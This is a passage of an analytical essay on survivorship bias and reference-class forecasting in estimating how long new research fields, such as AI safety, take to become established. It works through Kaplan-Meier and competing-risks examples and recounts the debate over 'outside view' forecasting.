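Whether a sample is badly selected also depends on the research question. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that debates about it sometimes stall over disagreements about the dependent variable. A list of established fields is useful for studying why one took five years to become established and another took 26, but it is a poor guide to how much longer a 15-year-old field will take, because that field might never become established.

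### Why a warning is not enough

Telling readers that a sample contains only successes may not be enough to make them allow for it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found that people given such a warning still relied heavily on the examples.

They recruited people online to bet on one of two unnamed company founders, a college graduate or a college dropout. Participants would win a dollar if their founder had built a company worth more than $1 billion. Before betting, one group saw five companies of that size with the names of founders who had graduated. Another group saw the same five companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out. A control group saw no examples.

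Lifchits and colleagues told both groups that saw examples that there were plenty of successful founders of the other kind. They asked questions to check that participants understood that the examples were biased and that the bet concerned founders from a representative database. They excluded anyone who answered wrongly, which left 1,317 of 1,650 people.

Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of the control group and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. Most people in every group were at least fairly confident of their choice. Many also offered causal explanations, for example that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative, although the researchers had given none.

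Everyone who saw examples also got the warning, so the experiment can't measure how much the warning helped, but a gap of 55 percentage points remained despite it. Part of this gap may come from making people choose between two options, because a small change of opinion can be enough to switch a bet. But people's confidence also differed. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), it averaged 45 after they saw graduates and −21 after they saw dropouts.

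Grant-makers reading history may be more careful than online workers betting a dollar. But a well-told account of how a foundation transformed a field is much more persuasive than five names in a table. Ditkoff and Grindle correctly caution that 15 cases cannot establish causation, but this probably does little to protect their readers from inferring it.

### Starting from attempts

A better study starts with cases that could have gone either way and counts how many went each way. The sociologist Doug McAdam had long objected to his colleagues' reliance on single major protest movements, which makes movements look more common than they are and obscures what produces them. McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes an alternative that he and Hilary Boudet tried between 2006 and 2011.

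Researchers studied 20 American communities where developers had proposed large energy projects. The federal government considered each project risky enough to the environment to require a formal review. Some 40 years of scholarship suggested that many of these communities would organise against the projects. Only one did, and its movement was short-lived and tame. The 20 communities held 28 protests in total, 24 of them in that one community, and none led to an arrest, an injury or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

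A researcher who had studied only the one community with a movement would have found a serious threat followed by protest, and might well have concluded that the threat explained the protest. But the other 19 communities faced threats too. McAdam now puts more weight on whether people come to see something as a threat, and on whether an existing group, such as a church, takes up the cause. Twenty cases are too few for a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the true share of communities that mobilise could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. Even 25% is far lower than books about famous movements would suggest.

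For research, the equivalent would be to list serious unsolved problems and count how many of them ever acquired a field.

William Gamson, another sociologist, started from groups that had already organised. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he took a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents had come to accept it as a legitimate representative of its cause, and whether the people it spoke for had gained new benefits.

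| | New benefits | No new benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by opponents | 20 | 5 |
| Not accepted | 6 | 22 |

Of the groups, 38% won both acceptance and benefits, and 42% won neither. The six that won benefits without acceptance resemble research problems that are solved without a field becoming established. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s is a well-known case of this kind. It never won the $200 monthly pension it wanted for Americans aged 60 and over, but it did influence the Social Security Act of 1935. Anyone who counted only lasting organisations would miss successes like these.

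Gamson drew his list from historical writing, so it left out groups that no historian had mentioned, and the true failure rate was probably higher than 42%. His results differ from McAdam and Boudet's because the groups he studied had already overcome the obstacle that stopped 19 of the 20 communities. A failure rate for research fields would likewise depend on whether the count began with problems, proposals or organised groups of researchers.

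### Why research fields have no such list

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross came closest to applying this approach to research. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), they treat intellectual change as something like a social movement. They study collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Some grow into new fields, while others change an existing one.

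Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) sets out the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when prominent scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as jobs and funding, and to places such as laboratories and conferences where members can recruit others. Success also depends on framing its ideas to connect with what scholars in existing fields already care about.

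Frickel and Gross deliberately considered failed movements, which puts them ahead of most writers on the subject. But they offered their propositions as a starting point, based on the case studies they had seen rather than a comprehensive survey. Understanding Society objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of generalisations about favourable conditions, with little detail on how those conditions work in particular cases.

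Because the definition requires resistance, it excludes new programmes that other scholars welcomed, and those may well be the quickest to succeed. None of Snodin and Kinniment's eight successful fields faced pushback from mainstream scientists in the year it became established. The theory may not apply to these fields unless they met some quieter form of resistance, such as competition for posts.

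In an interview that Muehlhauser (2014) published as *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel acknowledged that case studies provide rich detail about single movements but little evidence about the broader conditions that produce them. He wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and long periods, like those that scholars of protest have made by recording strikes, marches and boycotts from old newspapers. Those scholars found that protests come in waves. Frickel suspected that new academic fields do too, pointing to social psychology and criminology in the 1930s, and to women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s.

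Frickel acknowledged that these examples were far from comprehensive, and they are also all fields that survived. The 1970s may have produced an unusual number of attempts to start new fields, or universities may have kept more of those attempts going. Only a list that included the failures could show which explanation is right. Frickel had difficulty finding a way to collect data that would identify movements systematically across disciplines and over long periods. Publication records and topic modelling, in which software sorts texts by subject, seemed somewhat promising.

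*The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) shows what a nearly complete list can look like in an easier case. Denrell and Kovács tracked all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive between 1990 and 2006. Only 8.12% of them were mentioned five or more times in a year, and only 3.28% ten or more times. When they limited the analysis to words that had once been popular, they overestimated how much a rise in popularity led to further rises. They kept even misspellings in the full list, because nobody can reliably decide in retrospect which words might have caught on.

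This works for words because the newspaper printed every one of them. A field is a group of people, and a new phrase in the title of a paper does not show that a group formed around it. McAdam and Boudet could rely on a federal law that required a formal review of each risky project, but no law makes scientists register an attempt to start a field. Someone could list first workshops, new journals or new funding programmes instead, and check 20 years later what became of each. That would uncover many forgotten failures, but it would miss attempts that ended before anyone held a workshop, and problems that a few people solved without one.

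## How missing fields change the estimated time

The argument that new fields take decades confuses how long successful fields take to succeed with how likely a field is to succeed by a given year. A list of established fields is evidence only about the first.

Suppose a university asks everyone who has just received a doctorate how long it took, and the average answer is six years. A new student might conclude that he will probably have a doctorate in six years. But the university did not ask anyone who had dropped out or was still writing, so his chance could be much lower. The two quantities are related as follows:

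P(established by year t) = P(ever established) × P(established by year t, if ever established)

If half of all successes come within 18 years, but only 40% of fields ever succeed, a new field has a 20% chance of succeeding within 18 years. The forum comment that gave 30 to 40 years estimated how long maturity takes but not how often fields reach it. Optimists can also leave out the success rate, by reading a median of 18 years as a 50% chance of success by year 18.

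Snodin and Kinniment dated only ten technology fields, but these are enough to show how much each kind of missing case could matter. The calculations add only hypothetical fields to these ten real ones.

### Including the unfinished fields

The eight successes took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, an average of 23.5. The other two fields had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming established. Statisticians call such cases censored, because observation stopped before the outcome happened. These two had already taken longer than most of the successes, so leaving them out makes the average too low. Even if both had become established the moment observation stopped, the average for all ten would be 25.9 years.

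Snodin handled them with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from 1958 that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. It uses each unfinished case for as long as someone watched it and then drops it from the count. For every year in which a field became established, one divides the number established that year (d) by the number still unestablished and under observation just before (n). Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share that went on waiting. Multiplying these shares together gives S(t), the share of fields not yet established after t years:

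S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every such year up to t

S is the share of fields that have not yet succeeded, so a low S is a good result here, unlike in medicine, where S is the share of patients still alive.

| Years since origin | Unestablished and under observation | Became established | Share that went on waiting | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
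| 17 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 30% |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

By year 26, 70% of the fields were established. The two unfinished fields drop out of the data at years 31 and 40, so only clean meat, the slowest field to succeed, is still under observation at year 63.

The average time is the area under this curve. S is 100% for the first five years, 90% for the next 11, 70% for one year, 60% for two, 50% for seven and 30% for the last 37:

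5 + 9.9 + 0.7 + 1.2 + 3.5 + 11.1 = 31.4 years

This is the figure of 31 that Snodin reports, and it is nearly eight years longer than the average of the successes alone. It falls within the commenter's range of 30 to 40 years, but this is weak support for the comment because most of the figure comes from one field. When an unfinished case drops out, the method in effect shares its weight among the fields that lasted longer. Only clean meat lasted longer than these two, so the method treats both as if they will also take 63 years. Clean meat therefore counts three times and supplies 18.9 of the 31.4 years. The median changes much less, rising from 18 years to 19, the first year by which half of the ten fields were established.

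Snodin also gives a 90% probability of establishment by year 63. The curve gives no information about the years just before that, since it stays at 70% from year 26 and then jumps to 100% at year 63. Taken literally, it rules out any field needing longer than 63 years, but Snodin warns against reading it that way. If either unfinished field never becomes established, the average time to establishment is not finite.

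It would still be premature to dismiss the two. Counted the same way, clean meat was about 45 years old in 1995, older than either of them. According to Kinniment's rough research notes, *Clean Meat*, the field's founder, Willem van Eelen, had spent those decades experimenting part-time while working as a doctor, and NASA was only starting to fund research on growing meat for long space flights. Anyone drawing up the list that year would have had good reason to call the field stalled. Similarly, Snodin and Kinniment describe how deadly side effects in animals halted progress on RNA vaccines in the mid-1990s and convinced many people that the field was a dead end, until two scientists solved the problem after about a decade of work. A stalled field looks the same as a slow success until the slow one succeeds, so it makes sense to treat unfinished fields as censored rather than failed.

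### The chance for a field that already exists

Someone who wants to know whether a field will be ready in time usually has a particular field in mind, and it already has some years behind it. The average for all fields is the wrong figure for this purpose, because it includes fields that succeeded at an earlier age. For a field that is still unestablished at age a, the chance that it becomes established within the next T years is

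1 − S(a + T) / S(a)

A field aged 12 with five years left has a 33% chance of becoming established in that time, because S(12) is 90%, S(17) is 60%, and 1 − 0.6/0.9 is 33%. Counting gives the same answer, because nine of the ten fields were still unestablished at age 12 and three of those nine became established by age 17. If the list included only the successes, the chance would be three in seven, or 43%, so leaving out the two unfinished fields raises the estimate by about ten percentage points.

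The 33% is the chance that a field becomes established, not that it solves the problem it exists to solve. The estimate is also based on only nine fields, three of which became established. Even if the nine were a random sample of 12-year-old fields, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Small changes in a field's assumed age or the time it has left can change the estimate sharply. The commenter thought that alignment was 10 to 15 years old. With five years left, the formula gives 0% for a field aged 10 and 44% for a field aged 15. For a 12-year-old field, it gives 0% with three years left, 44% with ten and 67% with 20. The zeros appear because none of the ten fields became established between year 5 and year 16, which doesn't mean that a field can't do so. A bigger sample would make the estimate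 change more gradually, but until someone collects one, "perhaps one in three" is about as precise as the data allow.

### When the count begins

All these figures depend on when each field began, and clean meat has at least four defensible start dates. Snodin and Kinniment start from van Eelen's experiments in the 1950s, though Kinniment doubts that van Eelen advanced the science much. Van Eelen seems to have contributed mainly by interesting other Dutch scientists, and perhaps some officials and businesspeople, in the idea.

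Historians of the field have chosen different starting points. *Making Sense of Making Meat* (Stephens et al., 2019) gives cultured meat a laboratory history of nearly two decades, beginning with NASA-funded work at Touro College in New York and with artists who grew tissue for exhibitions. Kinniment dates NASA's contract with Touro to 1999 and NASA's first funding for cultured meat to around 1995. One could also start in 2005, when the activist Jason Matheny and several tissue engineers published a plan for large-scale production, though Kinniment thinks that even then the field had "just started to rear its head". A consortium of researchers held the first international conference in 2008 and dissolved soon afterwards for lack of money.

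Each choice gives a different time to establishment in 2013.

| Start of clean meat | Years to 2013 | Average of the eight successes | Chance for a 12-year-old field within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Eelen's experiments, about 1950 | 63 | 23.5 | 33% |
| First NASA funding, about 1995 | 18 | 17.9 | 33% |
| NASA's contract with Touro, 1999 | 14 | 17.4 | 44% |
| Production plan, 2005 | 8 | 16.6 | 38% |

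Moving clean meat's start to 2005 lowers the successful fields' average time by almost seven years. The chance that a 12-year-old field succeeds by age 17 changes less, and it can rise or fall as the start date moves, because it is affected only by whether clean meat was still unestablished at 12 and, if so, whether it succeeded by 17.

The estimate that includes the unfinished fields changes more drastically. With clean meat at eight years, the longest case on the list is a field that had still not succeeded after 40 years. The curve stops there with 20% of fields unestablished, and nothing in the data shows when, or whether, they will succeed. The average of 31.4 years can therefore no longer be calculated, and we can say only that the average for the ten fields is at least 20.4 years.

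Genetic circuits, the fastest field, is no easier to date. It took five years on Snodin and Kinniment's count, from 1995 to 2000. But in *Genetic Circuits*, Kinniment traces the idea to shortly after 1961, when François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that cells regulate themselves through molecular circuits. Biologists soon imagined building such circuits, but they first needed cloning, large databases of genetic parts, and a cheap way to copy DNA, which were not all available until the 1990s. Most of the slow work had therefore happened in other fields before the count began. By the late 1990s, several groups were working on the problem.

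If both fields are dated from the original idea, genetic circuits were about 39 years old in 2000 and clean meat was 81 in 2013, because Winston Churchill predicted in 1932 that people would one day grow only the parts of an animal they wanted to eat. The average of the eight successes is then 30 years, exactly the commenter's minimum. If both fields are dated from their first major government funding, in about 1995 for clean meat and 1997 for genetic circuits, the average is 17.6 years. The choice between these two sensible rules, for only two of the eight fields, changes the average by more than 12 years.

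Kinniment also tried a mechanical rule, which dated a field's takeoff to the first year in which it either published 20 papers or began four years of rapid growth in publications. By this rule, clean meat took off in 2006 and genetic circuits in 1999. That would shorten the time to establishment from 63 years to seven for clean meat, and from five years to one for genetic circuits. But Snodin reports that they never found a paper-count rule they were happy with. Searches for a young field's papers return many irrelevant ones and miss others because researchers have not yet settled on a vocabulary.

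The comparison fields and the new field need the same kind of starting point, although no one kind is correct for every purpose. If clean meat is dated from one doctor's part-time experiments, then a new field should be dated from its own first lone enthusiast, which probably makes it older than its members think. Dating old fields from their earliest pioneer and AI safety from its first salaried groups would make the remaining wait look longer than the evidence supports.

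### Adding stalled fields

Stalled fields, which still exist after decades but never became established, are the easiest missing fields to model. Suppose Snodin and Kinniment missed ten of them, each observed for 40 years. Adding these to the original ten makes 20 fields. With the original start dates restored, the same seven fields were established by year 26, so the share falls from 70% to 35%.

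Adding ten stalled fields raises the number still unestablished at age 12 from nine to 19, but the number of those that succeeded by year 17 stays at three. The 12-year-old field with five years left therefore has an estimated 16% chance of succeeding in time, down from 33%. Adding 21 stalled fields instead of ten would lower the estimate to 10%, and adding 51 would lower it to 5%.

The median time among successful fields stays at 18 years when the missing fields are added, because none of the added fields succeeded. A historian could find a hundred stalled fields without changing the usual answer to "how long do fields take?" A timescale taken from successful fields can therefore look solid even though it provides almost no information about how likely a field is to succeed.

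The average of all 20 fields is useless here. The method gives 47 years, but only by assuming that every unfinished field will succeed in year 63, like clean meat. The share of fields established by a given year is more reliable, as long as most of the fields have reached that year. All ten stalled fields were still under observation at year 26, so the 35% established by then does not depend on what happens to them later.

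### Adding fields that dissolved early

Suppose instead that the ten missing fields each dissolved after three years. A dissolved field can no longer become established, so statisticians treat dissolution as a competing outcome, an event that prevents the one they are studying. The ten dissolved fields stay in the total permanently, so the share established by year 26 is 7 out of 20, again 35%.

Of the 13 fields in the remaining 65%, ten have dissolved and three, or 15% of the total, are still developing. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* makes a similar point about patients, that subtracting the share who had one outcome from 100% does not give the share who had none of the outcomes.

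An easy mistake is to treat the failures as censored. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* explains that the standard Kaplan-Meier method censors a patient if researchers lose track of him, the study ends before the event happens to him, or something else makes the event impossible. A dissolved field would belong in the last group. The ten failures would then drop out of the count at year 3, before any field had become established, leaving the original ten fields and the original table. The estimate would still be 70%.

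The method goes wrong because it assumes that the cases that dropped out had the same prospects as the ones that remained. That is reasonable for a field that was still active when the researchers stopped watching, but makes no sense for one that no longer exists. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* describes the same problem with artificial hips. A patient who has died will never need a worn-out implant replaced, so censoring the dead exaggerates how many patients will need a replacement.

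The error can be large in real data. *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* is a study of patients whose kidney failure was treated with peritoneal dialysis, which filters the blood through the lining of the abdomen. They could leave the treatment by dying, getting a transplant, or switching to haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine.

| Outcome within five years | Kaplan-Meier, other outcomes censored | Competing outcomes | Observed share |
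|---|---|---|---|
| Died during the treatment | 50% | 30% | 27.9% |
| Switched to haemodialysis | 59% | 32% | 28.4% |
| Received a transplant | 39% | 26% | 23.8% |

The Kaplan-Meier figures add up to 148%, although no patient can leave the treatment in more than one of these ways. The competing-outcome figures add up to 88%, and the remaining 12% of patients were still on the treatment. These figures are slightly higher than the observed shares because they allow for patients with less than five years of follow-up.

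According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, people have read estimates like the 70% as the probability in an ideal world where the other outcomes do not exist. For research fields, that would be a world in which no field ever dissolves. A funder who could guarantee a field's survival might want this number. But it is right only if the fields that dissolved would otherwise have done as well as those that lasted, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this kind of assumption untestable. Fields that collapse within three years probably tend to have weaker ideas or less committed members, so 70% is likely too high even for that world.

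Early failures lower a new field's chances, but they don't affect the 12-year-old field, which is already past the age at which those ten dissolved. Its chance is still three out of nine, or 33%. If the ten fields had instead dissolved at year 15, all of them would have been among the unestablished fields at age 12, and the chance would fall to 16%, the same as with ten stalled fields.

### Adding fast successes

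Now suppose the missing cases were eight fields that became established after four years and left so little trace that nobody listed them. There would be 16 successes instead of eight, and half of them would have taken four years. The median would fall from 18 years to 4.5, and the share established by year 26 would rise from 70% to 83%.

The typical time from this list makes fields seem to mature very quickly, but the 12-year-old field is already too old to be one of the fast ones. Of the nine fields still unestablished at age 12, three succeeded by year 17, so its chance of succeeding by then is again 33%.

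Unrecorded fast successes are therefore a better reason to start a new field than to expect an older one to finish soon. If a small, well-defined problem could have its own field in four years, someone with only five years might reasonably try to start one. That depends on early failures not being far more common than fast successes, and nobody has counted either.

### Adding successes that have not happened yet

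Slow fields can also be missing because they have not had time to mature. Suppose that two fields start every year from 2000 onwards, one that will take 10 years to mature and one that will take 30. The true average is 20 years. In 2026 a historian lists every field that has matured. All 17 of the 10-year fields that started between 2000 and 2016 are on the list. The first 30-year field will not mature until 2030, so the list contains none of them, and its average is 10 years.

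Right truncation is a flaw in which a field enters the data only if its outcome has already happened, so slow fields that started recently are missing. Under censoring, the historian still lists the unfinished fields and knows the minimum time each will take.

If the historian also recorded the unfinished fields, the Kaplan-Meier method could correct most of the error. By 2026, 34 fields would have reached the age of 10, and 17 of them would have matured at that age, so the method would correctly estimate that half of all fields mature in 10 years. It still could not show how long the other half will take. Without the unfinished fields, the historian can only wait for more fields to mature. The average of the matured fields would be about 14 years in 2036 and 17 in 2050, and would slowly approach 20 after that.

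This affects the ten-field data only partly, because they include two unfinished fields. But Snodin and Kinniment's preference for recent fields still makes success look faster than it is, because a field that began in 1995, as genetic circuits did, could count as a success in 2021 only if it succeeded within 26 years. Their preference for large fields may make success look slower, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

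A bigger list of successes would not remove the problem. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 major scientific fields to find out which methods and tools made them possible. Using 350 fields instead of eight would allow a much more precise estimate of how long successful fields took. But a field has to succeed before anyone calls it major, so the list would not show how many attempts failed. The most recent fields on it would also be disproportionately fast.

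### Which way the bias runs

Survivorship bias can skew the estimate in either direction. Counting the missing stalled fields and early failures strengthens the pessimistic argument, because success is then rarer than the established fields suggest. Counting missing fast successes weakens it by showing that success can be quicker. The size of the effect, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the figure being estimated.

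| Fields included | Median time of the successes | Established by year 26 | Chance for a 12-year-old field within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten real fields | 18 years | 70% | 33% |
| Plus ten hypothetical stalled fields, watched for 40 years | 18 years | 35% | 16% |
| Plus ten hypothetical failures at year 3 | 18 years | 35% | 33% |
| Plus eight hypothetical successes at year 4 | 4.5 years | 83% | 33% |
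| Plus all 28 hypothetical fields | 4.5 years | 39% | 16% |

The last row shows why a single "typical time" can be misleading. If all three kinds of field were missing in these numbers, the typical success would take only four and a half years, but most fields would still be unestablished after 26 years, and the 12-year-old field would be in a worse position than the original data suggested. Someone could therefore quote this list accurately to support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view.

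For a field that is already 12, the only missing cases that count are those that were also unestablished at that age. These need not all be discouraging. Snodin and Kinniment may have overlooked smaller fields that became established without much publicity at, say, 15 years. Ten hypothetical fields of that kind would raise the chance from 33% to 68%. In general, if x is the number of missing fields that were unestablished at 12 and did not succeed by 17, and y is the number that did succeed between those ages, the chance is

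(3 + y) / (9 + x + y)

With ten of each, the estimate rises from 33% to 45%. Including the missing cases would lower the 33% only if fewer than one in three of them succeeded during those five years. That seems likely, because successes are much easier to find, but no one has measured it. A historian could do so by finding fields that were still struggling at 12 years old and checking where they were five years later, without reconstructing every short-lived workshop and forgotten quick fix.

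## Choosing which fields to compare

Even with a complete record of fields that were still struggling at 12 years old, a forecaster would have to choose which of them to compare with a new field. Counting all of them, only those that aimed at a technology, or only those that began after 1950 could each lead to a different forecast.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) gives a compact formal version. Take a case that belongs to two classes, A and B, neither of which lies entirely inside the other, and suppose that

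P(success given A) ≠ P(success given B)

Both frequencies may be perfectly accurate, but they give no guidance about which one to use.

Suppose that 60% of fields that study software become established within 20 years, but only 20% of fields that eminent scientists attack do. A new software field under attack belongs to both classes. There may be too few past software fields that also came under attack, perhaps two or none, to estimate its chances from them. Choosing a figure between 20% and 60% isn't safe either, because the true rate for such fields could fall outside that range. If scientists only attack software fields that are doing well, it could be 80%.

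Hans Reichenbach, who described the problem of choosing a comparison class in 1949, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But each feature added to the definition of the class leaves fewer members, even as it makes them more like the new case. Snodin and Kinniment's 29 yes-or-no factors have more than 500 million possible combinations, so a forecaster who insisted on matching all of them would probably find no past field to compare.

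Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects definitions of probability based on logic, physical tendencies or degrees of belief, although people often treat it as a difficulty only for frequency definitions. Some versions of these escape the problem, but in Hájek's view they do so by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar argument in reply to a proposal that doctors treat a probability as a degree of belief about the individual patient. The doctor still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine that belief.

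*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that this "is not actually a problem", because people construct probabilities when they build a model. If a model gives every member of a group the same probability, the predicted number of successes matches the real number only when that probability equals the group's success rate. For the ten technology fields, seven of which were established by year 26, that probability is 70%. But a model could also give 87.5% to each of the eight fields that eventually succeeded and 0% to the other two, and the predicted total would still be seven. This argument may well resolve the puzzle about which probability is true, but it doesn't help a funder decide which one to act on.

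Knowing the causes sometimes settles which comparison to use. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* discusses a woman at a club who took a man named Franklin for an attendant because of his race. His clothes would have been a far better guide, since clubs put attendants in uniform so that people can recognise them. Nobody knows nearly as well what sets the pace of a research field.

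### Why the method works for railways

Reference class forecasting is a practical technique for using past cases to make predictions. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, noticed that people predict mostly from the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. They proposed that an expert should choose a class of similar cases, estimate the spread of its outcomes, and make an intuitive guess about the new case. The expert should then judge how well such guesses usually predict outcomes and move the guess towards the class average.

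In their example, a publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing at random would achieve 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected forecast is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

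With a score of 0, the forecast would be the class average. Knowledge of the particular case therefore still counts, but only to the extent that such knowledge has predicted outcomes in the past. Publishers can check their old guesses against sales, but people who guess when a research field will mature can rarely check even one.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

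The expert was asked about similar projects, not just finished curricula, so the answer included the failures. "Seven to ten years" alone would have been true of the teams that finished, but it would have left out the 40% chance of never finishing.

Flyvbjerg turned the method into a procedure for British transport planners. They choose a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class for roads had 172 completed projects. The table shows how much planners should add to a budget to have a 50% or 80% chance of staying within it.

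| Type of project | Added for a 50% chance | Added for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

The choice of class matters even here. Flyvbjerg's scheme counts guided buses on wheels as roads and guided buses on tracks as rail. At the 80% level, a £100 million bus project would need a budget of £132 million if classed as a road and £157 million if classed as rail.

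But transport planners have advantages that historians of science lack. They can compare a project's budget at a definite moment, when the decision to build is made, with its final cost in the same units. They also have many projects to draw on. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG A1.2 Cost Estimation* describes the method as analysing "large samples of projects", and Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* added more cases to every class. If the 172 roads were a random sample, a share of 80% would be accurate to within about six percentage points. On the same assumption, the 70% of technology fields established by year 26 could reflect a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

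Flyvbjerg's sample includes only completed road projects. The same restriction would be a serious flaw in a study of research fields, but it matters less for planners, who want to know what a road will cost if they build it.

More data also lets forecasters test their reference classes. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) offers a framework for choosing which companies to compare when predicting a firm's sales growth. The choice involves Reichenbach's trade-off, since a narrower class contains more similar companies but fewer of them. Companies report new sales every year, so forecasters can soon see that a badly chosen class predicts poorly, whereas a bad class of research fields might go unnoticed for 30 years.

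The method's inventors recognised its limits. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant record of past outcomes, and Flyvbjerg accepts that suitable classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being compared. Development projects in different technologies may be easier to compare by percentage budget overrun than by total cost. For research fields, one could compare how many times longer they took than their founders predicted. That would require dated predictions from founders, including the founders of fields that failed.

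### The dispute over outside views

Forecasters call a prediction from similar past cases an outside view, and a prediction from the details of the case an inside view. The evidence for outside views is strong where people have tested them. *Inside/Outside View* describes an experiment in which detailed planning made students' forecasts worse. Students who pictured exactly how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

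The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasts of the distant future should also start from classes of past cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, disagreed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He wrote that no past situations were similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not require such close similarity.

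Yudkowsky's later essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* compares three reference classes proposed for self-improving AI. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and estimated that the next such change would make the economy double every one or two weeks. Another writer grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true, and so expected no such transformation. Yudkowsky himself proposed grouping it with the origin of life and the beginning of deliberate human design, which suggests a break with everything before it. Whichever forecast came true, its supporters could say afterwards that they had chosen the right class. Yudkowsky called this exchange of favoured classes "reference class tennis".

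The essay accepts some predictions from past cases. If a student has handed in the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline, the next one will probably arrive then too, whatever the student says. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The new assignment is as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, and much the same causes are probably at work in all of them. Farming and self-improving AI don't meet that standard, so the success of outside views in predicting homework is weak evidence that they will work there.

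Hanson's best reply, in the comments, is that causal reasoning relies on abstractions too. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" omit a lot, and someone should check how well earlier forecasters did when they reasoned from such terms. By this argument, inside and outside views differ in degree. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use longer chains of inference from features that are harder to check. A poor reference class may be a weak guide, but someone who abandons it for a detailed story may just be adopting reasoning whose weaknesses are harder to see.

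Both of them seem right about research fields. Ten technologies as different as batteries and fusion power can hardly be treated as samples from one population, so their record deserves much less trust than a student's. But nobody has shown that detailed reasoning about a young field's prospects predicts better. The record is best used as a rough starting estimate that a good argument about the particular field can change substantially.

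Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster, has proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had noticed people applying it to reference classes, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, deference to experts, corrections for bias, and suspicion of ideas that sound weird. People had called one well-known model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. He argues that the experiments support only some of these methods, but the term lends prestige to all of them. He does not object to reference classes, but wants people to name the method they are using.

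Some readers defended the term. One argued that most of these methods have something in common, because they use statistical patterns and avoid a causal model of the thing itself. That reader thought it might be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to make clear that there are others. Yudkowsky worried that people would relabel their bad analogies as reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo answered that the phrase "reference class" at least prompts people to ask which class, and why that one. Those questions are useful here, because the forum comment that gave new fields 30 to 40 years could pass as an outside view, but it named no fields, so a reader who asked which class it used would find no answer.

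### Tests for a fair class

Forecasters can't prove that a reference class is the right one, but they can make it harder to rig. Four requirements follow from the ways samples go wrong.

A comparison class should be defined by features that people could see at the start, because a forecaster has to place a new field in it before the outcome is known. Snodin notes that individuals fought a "lone battle over many years" in clean meat, DNA nanotechnology and perhaps RNA vaccines. These three fields took more than 31 years on average, but part of that slowness comes from the definition, since a field that succeeds in five years can't have had a champion who struggled for decades. Early military or strategic interest, which Snodin saw in AI, fusion power and quantum computing, is a better feature because people could have observed it at the time. None of those three fields took longer than 26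 years.

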